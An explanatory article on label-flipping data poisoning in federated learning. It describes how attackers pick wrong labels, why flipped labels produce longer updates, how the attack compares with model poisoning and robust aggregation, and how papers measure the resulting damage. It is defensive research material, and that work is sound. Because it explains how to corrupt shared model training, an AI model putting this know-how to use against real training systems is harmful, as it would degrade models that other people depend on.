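In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels on a malicious client's training examples but nothing else. The client then trains as the server instructs, updating the model to reduce its loss on the wrong labels, and sends the resulting update. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", training on it makes the model more likely to classify dogs as cats.

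The attacker doesn't need to see the model, change the training code or know anything about the other clients. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a large organisation whose spam filter learns from its users. A few hostile users could spoil the filter by marking spam as legitimate mail.

### Ways to choose the wrong label

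The variants differ in how the attacker picks the new label. The table assumes C classes numbered from 0 to C − 1.

| Variant | New label for an example of class y | What the attacker needs | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A randomly chosen class | Access to the labels | Untargeted |
| Fixed reversal | C − 1 − y | Access to the labels | Untargeted |
| Source to target | One chosen class becomes another, and all other labels stay correct | Access to the labels | Targeted |
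| Least likely | The class to which a stand-in model gives the lowest probability | Access to the labels and a stand-in model | Untargeted |

With ten classes, the fixed reversal swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. With an odd number of classes, it leaves the middle class unchanged, because swapping classes in pairs always leaves at least one out. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the rule C − y for an odd number of classes, but this sends class 0 to a label C that does not exist.

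For the least-likely variant, Shejwalkar and colleagues train the stand-in model on the malicious clients' own data and relabel that data once, before federated training starts. On FEMNIST, the attack did less damage when the stand-in had a different architecture from the global model. Peng and colleagues use the current global model instead, so the labels can change from round to round, but this requires access to the model during training.

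An attack called "label-flipping" may be targeted or untargeted. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) relabel examples of one source class as one target class, such as airplane as bird, and explicitly call this a targeted attack. Zhang and colleagues list random, reversed and target labels under one heading and say that label-flipping can be used for either kind of attack, but their benchmark uses the targeted version.

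The difference affects how much of the damage shows up in overall accuracy. If a model misclassifies every example of one of ten equally common classes and handles the others as before, its accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. In one of Tolpegin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the model stopped recognising the source class altogether, yet its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is less clear when data is unevenly distributed across clients. If a client holds only 3s and 7s, the fixed reversal, which changes each label d to 9 − d, relabels them as 6s and 2s. The rule is untargeted, but it mostly harms recognition of 3s and 7s, as sign-flipping on the same data does.

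### How a wrong label becomes an update

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. The label is a list y, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is p − y.

Suppose the model gives an image of class 1 the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the correct label, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has length 0.37. Training moves against the gradient, so the step raises the score for class 1 and lowers the other two. If the attacker relabels the image as class 3, the gradient becomes (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with length 1.16. The step now lowers the score for class 1, raises the score for class 3, and is about three times as long.

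| Model's probabilities | Gradient length, correct label | Gradient length, relabelled as class 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 1.16 | 3.1 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.024 | 1.39 | 57 |

When a model gives both labels equal probability, training on either one changes it by the same amount. As the probability it gives the correct label approaches 1, training on that label changes the model very little, while training on the wrong label changes it more.

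The choice of wrong label also affects the length of the gradient on the scores. If the attacker picks class k, the squared length is ‖p‖² + 1 − 2pₖ, which is largest when pₖ is smallest. The least-likely variant therefore gives the longest gradient, to the extent that the stand-in model ranks the classes correctly. In the middle row, relabelling the image as class 2 would give a length of 1.07 instead of 1.16. Gradients from random labels also partly cancel when averaged. Over classes 2 and 3, the average gradient is (0.7, −0.3, −0.4), with length 0.86.

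The client's software then backpropagates the gradient through the network to the parameters, using the image and the current parameters but not the label. Label errors therefore enter the gradient only through p − y, as *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) notes. In a linear classifier, the gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c) times the input.

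This gives label-flipping an advantage over the two model poisoning attacks when the global model is already good. On the confident model in the last row, unscaled sign-flipping reverses a gradient of length 0.024, and the first step of gradient ascent is just as small. A sign-flipping client would need λ of about 57 to match the length of the flipped label's gradient, and the two updates would still point in different directions.

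*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* reports a toy experiment on label-flipping. The experimenters trained a small network on 1,000 points to tell whether exactly one of two numbers exceeded 0.5. They then added copies of a single point with its label flipped. When they used the most harmful point they found and its copies made up 10% of the data, one training step reduced accuracy to nearly the level of guessing. They warn that a two-class task may exaggerate the effect of a flipped label.

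### Where the pull stops

The pull of a wrong label weakens as the model begins to accept it. Suppose that honest clients hold an image of class 1 with the correct label, malicious clients hold the same image labelled as class 3, and every client takes one step per round. If β is the attacker share and the server takes the plain mean, the combined gradient reaches zero at

p = (1 − β, 0, β)

With β = 0.2, the model settles at an 80% probability for the correct class. Its loss on the image is 0.22 instead of nearly zero, but its prediction is still right. A consistent flip changes the prediction only when more than half the clients are malicious. If the malicious clients spread their labels evenly over the nine wrong classes in a ten-class task, they must make up more than 90% of all clients to change the prediction.

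The ratio of 57 in the table is consistent with this. It means that even a 2% share can stop the model from becoming more than about 98% confident, but cannot push its confidence much lower.

A large network can fit both the correct and the wrong labels without compromising in this way, because the mislabelled images are usually different photographs from the correctly labelled ones. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) describes this process in a single model trained on partly mislabelled data. The network first learns the correct labels. As the gradients from those examples fade, the mislabelled examples come to dominate, and the network eventually memorises them. New images that resemble the memorised ones may then get the wrong label, even if most of the training data was labelled correctly.

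The malicious clients' share of each class also matters more than their share of all clients. In the most uneven of Peng and colleagues' set-ups, each of ten clients holds all the training images of one class. Only one client is malicious, but no honest client has any correctly labelled images of that client's class.

### Why label-flipping is usually weaker than model poisoning

A label-flipping client trains towards a fixed optimum, a model that fits the wrong labels. In the one-parameter example used for gradient ascent, the honest clients' optimum is at an error of 0 and the global model starts at an error of 1. If the wrong labels move the malicious clients' optimum to an error of 2, 10 local steps produce an update of +0.651 and 50 steps produce +0.995. Gradient ascent produces +1.594 and +116 for the same numbers of steps.

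However long the client trains, its update cannot exceed 1 in the first round, because training stops at the wrong optimum. Under the plain mean, the global model does not diverge at any attacker share β. It settles at an error of 2β, which is 0.4 when β is 0.2.

Each example's contribution is also limited, because the length of p − y never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. It approaches that value when the model is certain of one class and the label is another. For a linear classifier, this limits the whole gradient. Peng and colleagues proved that if the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, a client can relabel any fraction of its examples and its gradient will still lie within 2√C · a of the honest clients' average gradient, where C is the number of classes and a is the greatest length of any client's average input. With ten classes, the limit is about 6.3a, whereas a model poisoner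 faces no limit unless the server imposes one.

The proof does not extend to deep networks, where the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights of other layers. But Peng and colleagues measured the same distance while training small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it stayed bounded there as well. (This is the basis for their result that the plain mean can withstand label poisoning better than robust rules when data is very uneven.)

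*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) points out that a model poisoner can always send the update that a poisoned dataset would produce, so the best model poisoning attack is at least as strong as the best data poisoning attack. A particular model poisoning attack can still be weaker than a particular data poisoning attack. For example, once the model is nearly trained, an unscaled sign-flipping client may well do less harm than a label-flipping client.

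Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* that label-flipping is hard to identify because it disturbs the update less than direct manipulation does.

### More flipped data makes a longer update

An attacker who cannot multiply an update by λ can still lengthen it by giving the client more mislabelled data. When Shejwalkar and colleagues increased the number of flipped examples on FEMNIST, the loss of the poisoned local model and the length of its update both rose steadily.

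One likely reason is that clients usually make a fixed number of passes over their data, so more examples mean more steps. The average honest client in their CIFAR-10 experiments holds about 50 images. With batches of ten, one pass takes five steps, while a malicious client with 100 times as much data would take 500. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the malicious client's update also gets more weight.

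The attacker gets that much data by pooling the examples of all the malicious clients and flipping the labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues get still more by adding random noise to existing examples and flipping the labels of the noisy copies. This goes beyond strict label-flipping because it creates new inputs as well as new labels, but it leaves the client's training procedure unchanged.

Accuracy drops grew only slightly with the amount of flipped data, even though the updates were longer. When at most 1% of clients were malicious, the drops on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 remained negligible even with 1,000 times the average client's data and plain-mean aggregation.

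Extra training data can be counterproductive for the attacker when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. The most effective attack against Multi-Krum uses only about as many examples as an ordinary client has, because more data would produce a longer update that lies too far from the others. Against norm bounding, the attacker still benefits from a large dataset.

Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest limiting how much data each client may use as a simple defence. The client's software can enforce this limit against a data poisoner, who leaves the software intact, but a model poisoner could remove the limit.

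### When poisoned data can match an arbitrary update

These results concern simple rules for choosing labels. Separate theoretical work shows that, in some settings, an attacker with the best possible poisoned dataset could achieve as much as one who sends arbitrary gradients.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model, with a penalty for moving far from the shared global one. The paper proves that if an attacker can bring the global model to a target by sending arbitrary gradients, some poisoned dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to the same target.

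The proof turns the gradient attack into a dataset in two steps:

1. The attacker's gradients settle towards a fixed value. The attacker finds a local model that would make an honest client send almost exactly that value.
2. The attacker labels a large number of inputs according to that local model. An honest training procedure then recovers the model from the data.

The second step works because the client's loss is a sum over its examples, so with enough examples it outweighs the penalty that ties the client to the global model. A data poisoner can therefore use a large volume of poisoned data to get the effect that a model poisoner gets by sending an arbitrary gradient.

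The theorem requires convex losses (with no separate valleys where training could get stuck), a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges. A client with enough honest data must also be able to recover its preferred model whatever the other clients send. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition. Deep networks generally do not, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so there is no unique model to recover. The theorem can still apply to a network's last layer if the earlier layers are fixed.

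A dataset that satisfies the theorem may also look strange. In linear regression, a single example can move the global model to any target, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label in proportion to the square of that number. In an experiment on MNIST, 2,000 poisoned examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker had placed these artificial images close to the boundaries between classes, where a label gives the most information about the model that produced it. Ordinary label-flipping, by contrast, only changes the labels of images that a client already has.

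*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* tested the question experimentally on deep networks. Its attacker knows the current parameters and can make new poisoned images at every training step, which is far more access than most data poisoners have. The attack is still limited because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network, so there are many harmful gradients that no image would produce.

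In the most successful version, poisoning 1% of the images made three of four CIFAR-10 runs diverge. The attack did not cause divergence when the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. With 20% of the images poisoned, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%. An attacker with a 1% share who sent gradients directly reduced accuracy in the same set-up to chance.

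The later theory covers robust aggregation rules. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the worst training loss that each kind of attacker can force. If f of n clients are malicious, a data poisoner can force an excess loss of the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then showed that a version of the trimmed mean keeps the excess to the same order even when malicious clients send arbitrary updates. The result assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that ζ is finite, and that the loss is smooth and has no flat regions away from its minimum.

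Data alone can do so much harm because a server cannot distinguish a poisoned client from an honest one with unusual data. The server therefore risks losing honest data if it ignores the unusual client, and being misled by an attacker if it does not. But the result concerns the worst case and assumes that the attacker can replace a client's entire dataset, so it does not imply that reversing labels is as harmful as the best model poisoning attack.

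Training loss is also only part of the damage. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, looked at the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. For convex losses and one particular robust rule, they proved that arbitrary updates can widen this gap strictly more than any data poisoning can, once at least a third of the clients are malicious. Up to a constant, the ratio between the two is at least

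(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

With 15 clients, this is 2 when five are malicious and about 3 when seven are. In a simulation with 15 clients, arbitrary updates also did more harm when fewer than a third of the clients were malicious, but it is still unknown whether their advantage in that range is more than a constant factor.

The difference comes from two restrictions on a data poisoner. Its updates are gradients of the same loss function, so they can change only gradually as the model changes. It must also choose its dataset before training begins, whereas a model poisoner can watch the other clients' messages and adapt. Boudou and colleagues point out that the 2022 equivalence does not cover robust aggregation, so it does not contradict their result.

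They also suggest that servers could require each client to prove cryptographically, without revealing its data, that its update came from a dataset it had committed to in advance. This would rule out sign-flipping and gradient ascent, but a label-flipping client would pass because it did train on the data it committed to.

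## Measuring the damage in a single training run

Testing the global model after every round, both in the attacked run and in a clean run with the same settings but no attack, gives two accuracy curves. Papers reduce the curves to a single number in different ways, and the choice can make the same attack look mild or severe. (New random seeds would change both curves, so one pair of runs is only one sample.)

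Let cₜ be the clean run's test accuracy after round t, aₜ the attacked run's, and T the last round. Three measures of the drop are

final-round drop: c_T − a_T

drop in best accuracy: max cₜ − max aₜ

tail-average drop: the mean of cₜ − aₜ over the last w rounds

Shejwalkar and colleagues use the drop in best accuracy and call it "attack impact". Its two maxima can come from different rounds.

### An invented example

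The figures in this table are invented, but an attack on a ten-class image task could produce them.

| Measure | Clean run | Attacked run | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy over all rounds | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Accuracy after the final round | 79% | 58% | 21 |
| Tail average | 79% | 66% | 13 |

Suppose each run lasts 100 rounds and the tail is the last ten. The clean run's accuracy stays at 79% throughout the tail, while the attacked run's is 74, 58, 72, 60, 74, 62, 70, 58, 74 and 58%. If training had stopped one round earlier, the final-round drop would have been 5 points instead of 21.

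Random selection of clients can cause swings like these. In the standard set-up of Tolpegin and colleagues, 5 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 5 per round, so about 58% of rounds include no malicious client. In one of their tests on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, the malicious clients relabelled coats as shirts. The final model recognised 89.6% of coats if the last round had no malicious client, but 51.5% if it had at least one.

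### When the best accuracy misses an attack

Suppose the two runs share a random seed and are identical until the attack begins after round s. The attacked run has then already reached the clean run's best accuracy up to that point, so its drop in best accuracy can be no larger than

(best clean accuracy over all rounds) − (best clean accuracy up to round s)

If the clean run peaks at 80% in round 70 and the attack begins in round 71, the attacker can reduce the model's accuracy to chance without lowering its best accuracy. The 4-point drop in the table could mean that the attack limited the model's accuracy from the start, or that it began once the model had reached 76%.

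The same problem affects Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for the plain mean. Their model poisoners scale up their updates so far that a single malicious update stops the global model from learning any further. The best accuracy is then the highest the model reached before the server first selected a malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 82.9% when 0.01% of clients were malicious. They conclude that the final model converges with high accuracy, but this drop could also come from a model that did well for most of the run and was useless at the end.

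The measure makes more sense if the server saves every global model and deploys the best one. Fang, Cao and colleagues tested this policy in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), using MNIST with 20 of 100 clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule. Under label-flipping, the last model misclassified 16% of test images, but the best model misclassified only 6%, the same as without an attack. The policy did not help against their strongest attack, which they tailored to the median using every client's local model. The last and best models both misclassified 32% of test images.

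The best model was picked by its error on the test images, which a real server could do only if it had labelled examples of its own. Taking the best of many noisy measurements also overstates how good the chosen model is, especially when accuracy swings widely from round to round.

### The tail average and its spread

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, propose reporting both the average drop over the last tenth of the rounds and how much it varies. If dₜ = cₜ − aₜ and the tail has w rounds, their two measures for untargeted attacks are

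BDA = (1/w) · Σ dₜ

BDV = √[(1/w) · Σ (dₜ − BDA)²]

BDA stands for "byzantine degradation accuracy" but measures a loss of accuracy, so a higher value is worse. The V in BDV stands for "variance", but BDV is a standard deviation because its formula takes a square root, and it is measured in percentage points. In the invented example, BDA is 13 points and BDV is 7 points, so the variance would be about 49.

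Chen and colleagues print the full formula only for the backdoor versions of these measures, and it sums over one more round than it divides by. In a run of 500 rounds, it adds up 51 values and divides by 50, which would turn a constant drop of 13 points into 13.26. Starting the sum one round later corrects this.

Neither BDA nor BDV depends on the order of the rounds. If the attacked run's ten values came in descending order, from 74% down to 58%, BDA and BDV would not change. But the model would be getting steadily worse rather than fluctuating, and further training would probably do more damage. BDV also includes any fluctuation in the clean run, because it measures the spread of the difference between the two curves.

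The tail average also depends on the length of the tail. Tolpegin and colleagues averaged over the last 125 of 200 rounds in one set of tests, because the attack began at round 75 and they wanted to remove the variation between individual rounds. Chen and colleagues would average over only the last 20. If an attack ends early and the model recovers before the tail begins, the tail average will be close to zero, even if clients used a badly damaged model for much of the run. A plot of both curves would show this temporary damage.

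Chen and colleagues published no BDA or BDV values for untargeted attacks. Their software includes sign-flipping and inner product manipulation, but they left out their untargeted results because these were incomplete, and all their result figures concern backdoors. Their finding that attacks become less stable under realistic conditions is therefore evidence about how often a backdoor works, not about how much accuracy an untargeted attack removes.

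### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

The test-loss increase is the attacked model's average loss minus the clean model's, on the same test examples after the same round:

ΔL = L(attacked model) − L(clean model)

The loss can reveal damage before any prediction changes, because it depends on how high the correct label's probability is, while accuracy depends only on whether that probability is the highest. If an attack lowers the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 on every example, accuracy stays at 100% but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.67.

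A few examples can also dominate the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 images, for an average loss of 0.11. If an attack lowers that probability to 10⁻¹⁰ on ten of the images, the average loss triples to 0.33, but accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

Loss can rise without any attack. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used ten honest clients to train a model to sort sketches into ten classes. Between rounds 10 and 50, the loss on the clients' validation examples rose from 0.409 to 0.436, although accuracy did not fall. They suggest that the model was growing more confident about a few examples it got wrong. Someone who compared an attacked model's loss only with its own earlier value would mistake this kind of rise for damage from the attack.

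Once an attack has reduced a model to guessing, accuracy can't fall much further, but the loss can rise without limit. A difference in loss between two such models mostly reflects how confident each is in its wrong answers, so it is a poor guide to which attack did more practical harm.

Accuracy can fall somewhat below chance. Before its final layer was trained, the sketch model of Perifanis and Pavlidis had an accuracy of 6% and a loss of 8.6, compared with 10% and 2.3 for a model that spreads its probability evenly. Accuracy can also be close to zero, but usually only when the model still separates the classes and consistently assigns them the wrong labels. Label-flipping could produce such a model if most clients swapped labels in the same way.

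### Error rates and percentages of percentages

Some papers report the error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy, so the increase in error rate equals the accuracy drop in percentage points. This is confusing when a paper gives the increase as a percentage of the original error rate. In one test, Fang and colleagues raised the error rate from 14% to 72%. Accuracy fell by 58 points, but they described the change as a relative increase in error rate of around 400%.

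Relative increases in error are large when the clean model makes few errors, so using them can reverse a comparison. The table shows two label-flipping results from Fang and colleagues, both with the trimmed mean.

| Task | Clean error rate | Attacked error rate | Relative increase | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis, two classes | 2% | 5% | 150% | 3 points |
| Colorectal tissue images, eight classes | 17% | 37% | 118% | 20 points |

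The attack did more damage on the breast cancer task by the relative measure. But that task has only 114 test examples, so a 3-point drop is three or four extra mistakes, while the 20-point drop on the tissue images is 200 in 1,000.

### The clean baseline and the chance level

The clean run should use the same aggregation rule as the attacked run, because a robust rule can lower accuracy by itself. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues measured a clean error rate of 4% with the plain mean and 11% with Krum. When they ran label-flipping against Krum, the error rate was 10%. Comparing that with the plain mean's clean run would suggest six points of damage, but comparing it with Krum's own clean run shows none. (The attacked run did one point better, which is presumably noise.)

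A drop also means little unless the reader knows how far accuracy could have fallen. If C classes are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/C. The share of the model's advantage over guessing that the attack removed is

(c_T − a_T) / (c_T − chance level)

Against Krum, the strongest attack in Fang and colleagues' tests reduced accuracy from 89% to 23% on MNIST and from 71% to 19% on the tissue images. The drop was larger on MNIST (66 points compared with 52), but accuracy there also started further above chance. Chance is 10% on MNIST and 12.5% on the tissue images, so the attack removed 84% of the model's advantage over chance on MNIST and 89% on the tissue images. On Fashion-MNIST, it left accuracy at 9%, about chance level, so a stronger attack could hardly have produced a larger drop.

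In a two-class task with equally common classes, random guessing is right half the time. Fang and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 97% to 83% on the breast cancer data. This 14-point drop removes about 30% of the model's advantage over random guessing.

If some classes are more common than others, a better comparison is a model that always predicts the most common class. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a fraud detector that approves every transaction is 99% accurate, so an attack that makes a detector useless might barely lower its accuracy.

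### Damage to individual classes

Recall measures how well the model recognises one class. For class i it is

Rᵢ = (test examples of class i that the model labels correctly) / (all test examples of class i)

If every class has the same number of test examples, overall accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, so it understates the damage from targeted label-flipping. When Tolpegin and colleagues had 10% of clients relabel airplanes as birds, recall for airplanes fell by 6.3 points, but the drop in overall accuracy works out at about half a point.

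Perifanis and Pavlidis tested the extreme case, in which all ten clients relabelled circles as donuts. The final model labelled 97.8% of circles as donuts, but its overall accuracy fell by only 9.7 points, to 87.9%. Both attacks were targeted, so they were meant to concentrate the damage in one class.

An untargeted attack can also affect classes unequally. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, then attacked it with a method tailored to their aggregation rule, the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy fell 28 points, from 70.8% to 42.7%, while recall for class 0 fell more than 58 points, from 75.8% to 17.3%.

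Recall for one class alone is a poor measure of an untargeted attack. If an attack makes the model classify every image as an airplane, recall for airplanes rises to 100% while the model becomes useless. Reporting recall for every class, or the average across classes, avoids this problem.

Average recall, or mean per-class accuracy, gives each class equal weight however many test examples it has. Khan and colleagues showed why this matters by removing 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except class 0 and then repeating the attack.

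| Measure on the unbalanced data | No attack | Under attack | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% | 20 |
| Mean per-class accuracy | 52% | 27% | 25 |
| Recall for class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% | 22 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than the 28 points it lost on the balanced data, but on the unbalanced data it mostly reflects class 0. The averages imply that recall for the other nine classes fell by about half, from about 48% to about 23%, compared with a quarter for class 0.

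The gap between overall and mean per-class accuracy also suggests that the test set was about as unbalanced as the training set. If so, a model that always predicted class 0 would score about 53%, more than the attacked model's 48%.

### Damage to individual clients

Clients have different data, so the same global model can work well for one and badly for another. To measure this, researchers test the global model separately on each client's own test examples. If client k has mₖ test examples and the model's accuracy on them is Aₖ, the accuracy over all the examples together is

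(Σ mₖAₖ) / (Σ mₖ)

Clients with many test examples dominate overall accuracy. Suppose one client has 900 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, and nine others each have 100 examples and an accuracy of 40%. Overall accuracy is 60%, although nine of the ten clients get only 40%.

Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients. They measured these results themselves on FEMNIST, with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious. Without an attack, the model's overall accuracy was 82%, and individual clients' accuracies clustered around it. Under the same tailored attack on the trimmed mean, overall accuracy fell to 66%, but most clients' accuracies were lower still, so the 16-point drop understates the damage for most clients.

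Some papers use "client accuracy" for the accuracy of a client's own local model, which is a different quantity. *BRFID* (2026) describes an intrusion detector in which three clients each contribute 100 decision trees that vote on every prediction. One client flipped some of its training labels. When it flipped 60% of them, the accuracy of its own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The combined model's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 points, because the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. The 15.6-point drop therefore measures only the damage to the attacker's own model.

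## Averaging the damage over repeated runs

An attack that lowers accuracy by 13 points in one pair of runs may lower it by 5 or 30 in the next, even if the researcher changes only the random seed. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment and average the results. How far a reader can trust the average depends on how many repeats there were, what changed between them, and whether a few went much worse than the rest.

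### What changes from one run to the next

| What varies | How it affects the damage |
|---|---|
| Which clients are malicious | If data is uneven, the attacker may control the only clients that hold some class |
| How the data is divided among clients | A more uneven division makes honest updates disagree more |
| The model's initial parameters | Training from different starting points leads to different models |
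| Which clients the server selects | The draw sets how many harmful updates enter each round |
| The order of the training batches | Small differences between gradients can grow over many steps |

Some attacks add random choices of their own, such as the new labels in random label-flipping.

Repeated runs show only the effects of what the researcher varies between them. Tolpegin and colleagues picked new malicious clients at random for each run, and gave this as their reason for repeating. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the first f clients on the list are malicious. This is fine if the data is IID or is divided among the clients again for each run. But if the division is uneven and fixed, the malicious clients hold the same data in every run. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, for example, the runs would test only one of the 4,845 possible choices.

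Experimenters can also remove a source of variation, the random selection of clients. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of untargeted attacks and robust aggregation rules, has every client take part in every round, because a random draw might contain mostly malicious clients and most robust rules assume an honest majority.

This can happen even when few clients are malicious. If 5 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 5 per round, about 0.5% of rounds have a malicious majority. A run of 200 rounds would have about one such round on average, but roughly four in ten runs would have none. Full participation removes this difference between runs, so experiments that use it probably understate how much the damage would vary under random selection.

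### The mean and its standard error

Suppose a researcher makes n pairs of runs, each with its own seed. Let dᵢ be the drop from the clean run to the attacked run in pair i, by any of the single-run measures. Then

mean damage: D = (1/n) · Σ dᵢ

standard deviation: s = √[Σ (dᵢ − D)² / (n − 1)]

standard error: SE = s/√n

The standard deviation measures how much the damage varies from run to run, and extra runs do not shrink it. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean damage. Papers may print either one after a "±" sign, and with ten runs the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

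A 95% confidence interval for the mean drop is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. If the drops are roughly normally distributed, the multiple is 2.26 for ten runs but 4.30 for three, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval is the mean plus or minus about 3 points for ten runs and about 10 points for three.

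Using the same seed for the clean and attacked runs in a pair makes the estimated drop in accuracy more precise, because some of the random variation affects both runs and cancels in the difference. Suppose clean and attacked accuracy each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The drop then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points if the two are uncorrelated, but only 1.3 if their correlation is 0.8. Pairing helps less when the attack is severe, since a collapsed model's accuracy is no longer correlated with the clean model's.

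If the attack draws random numbers from the same generator that selects clients, the two runs will select different clients from then on and will no longer be paired. Giving the attack its own generator avoids this.

### How much ten runs can settle

Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments show how much a result can depend on a single random draw. Their standard set-up had 50 clients, 5 of them malicious, and selected 5 clients per round for 200 rounds. The data was IID, so the choice of malicious clients made little difference. By default, they repeated each experiment ten times.

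One of their tables reports "loss averaged from 10 runs", where "loss" means the drop in recall, in percentage points, for the class that the attacker relabelled, not the training loss. They also compared final recall with and without a malicious client in the last round for six relabellings, including the relabelling of coats mentioned earlier.

The last round has no malicious client with probability

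C(45,5) / C(50,5) = 0.577

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. If r₀ is the recall without a malicious client in the last round and r₁ the recall with at least one, this draw alone gives final recall a standard deviation of

(r₀ − r₁) · √(0.577 × 0.423)

The two recall columns below come from Tolpegin and colleagues. The last three columns are calculated from them and do not appear in the paper.

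| Relabelling | Recall with a malicious client in the last round | Recall with none | Expected mean | Standard deviation, one run | Standard deviation, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Automobile as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% | 84.3% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Trouser as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 5.9 | 1.9 |
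| Coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% | 73.5% | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% | 63.3% | 11.5 | 3.7 |

These standard deviations are probably too low, because they leave out every other source of variation. They also make no distinction between last rounds with one malicious client and those with more, although about one in six of the last rounds with a malicious client has two or more.

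Over a whole run, the number of malicious updates varies much less. Malicious clients send about 100 of the 1,000 updates, with a standard deviation of 9. Final recall varies so much because it depends heavily on the last few rounds, for reasons given in the section on timing.

For coats, even the mean of ten runs has a standard deviation of 6 points. Tolpegin and colleagues found that coat recall fell by 29.2 points when 20% of clients were malicious and by 28.7 points when 30% were. Random variation could easily hide a real increase in damage from the extra malicious clients.

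The paper itself reports far less variation. In another table, also averaged over ten runs, the largest standard deviation in the relabelled class's recall is 1.45 points. This may be because the researchers averaged recall over several rounds before comparing runs.

Their two averages for airplanes suggest that a single-run standard deviation of 1.45 points is too low for final-round recall. With 10% of clients malicious, one table gives a loss of 10.2 points and the other 6.3, a gap of 3.9. If 1.45 were right, two independent ten-run averages would typically differ by well under one point. With the calculated value of 4.2, the gap would be about two standard errors, which is still unusual but much less surprising.

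### When a few runs collapse

The mean drop in accuracy can also be far from the drop in any single run. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 2 points in eight runs and by 60 points in the other two. The mean drop is then 13.6 points, and the median is 2.

The mean is useful for estimating the total damage over many training runs, while the median describes a typical run. A provider that trains one model may care most about the chance of a collapse, which can't be determined from either.

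The standard error in this example is 7.7 points, so the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −4 to 31 points. The formula works badly here because the results fall into two separate groups. Reporting that two of ten runs collapsed is more informative, although the true probability of collapse remains uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 3% to 56%.

With fewer runs, the results may not include a collapse. If each run has a 20% chance of collapsing, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs collapses, and the researcher then reports a mean drop of 2 points. If one of the three collapses, the mean drop is 21 points. Even with ten runs, there is an 11% chance of seeing no collapse.

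A paper can avoid much of this problem by plotting the drop from every run. Ten dots take up little more space than a bar with an error mark, and they show whether the damage is spread evenly across the runs or comes from two bad ones.

### Runs with infinite loss

Some attacked runs diverge, meaning their parameters grow until the computer can no longer represent them. The loss then becomes infinite or "not a number", the value that software returns for undefined arithmetic. Gradient ascent is especially likely to cause divergence. Li and colleagues examine exploding gradients, among other risks, in their *Blades* experiments.

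A single diverged run makes the mean loss infinite or undefined. Suppose nine attacked runs end with a loss of 0.9 and the tenth diverges. Leaving out the tenth gives a mean of 0.9, but removes the worst damage from the results. The median is also 0.9, and it includes all ten runs, counting the diverged one as infinite. If more than half the runs diverge, the median is correctly infinite.

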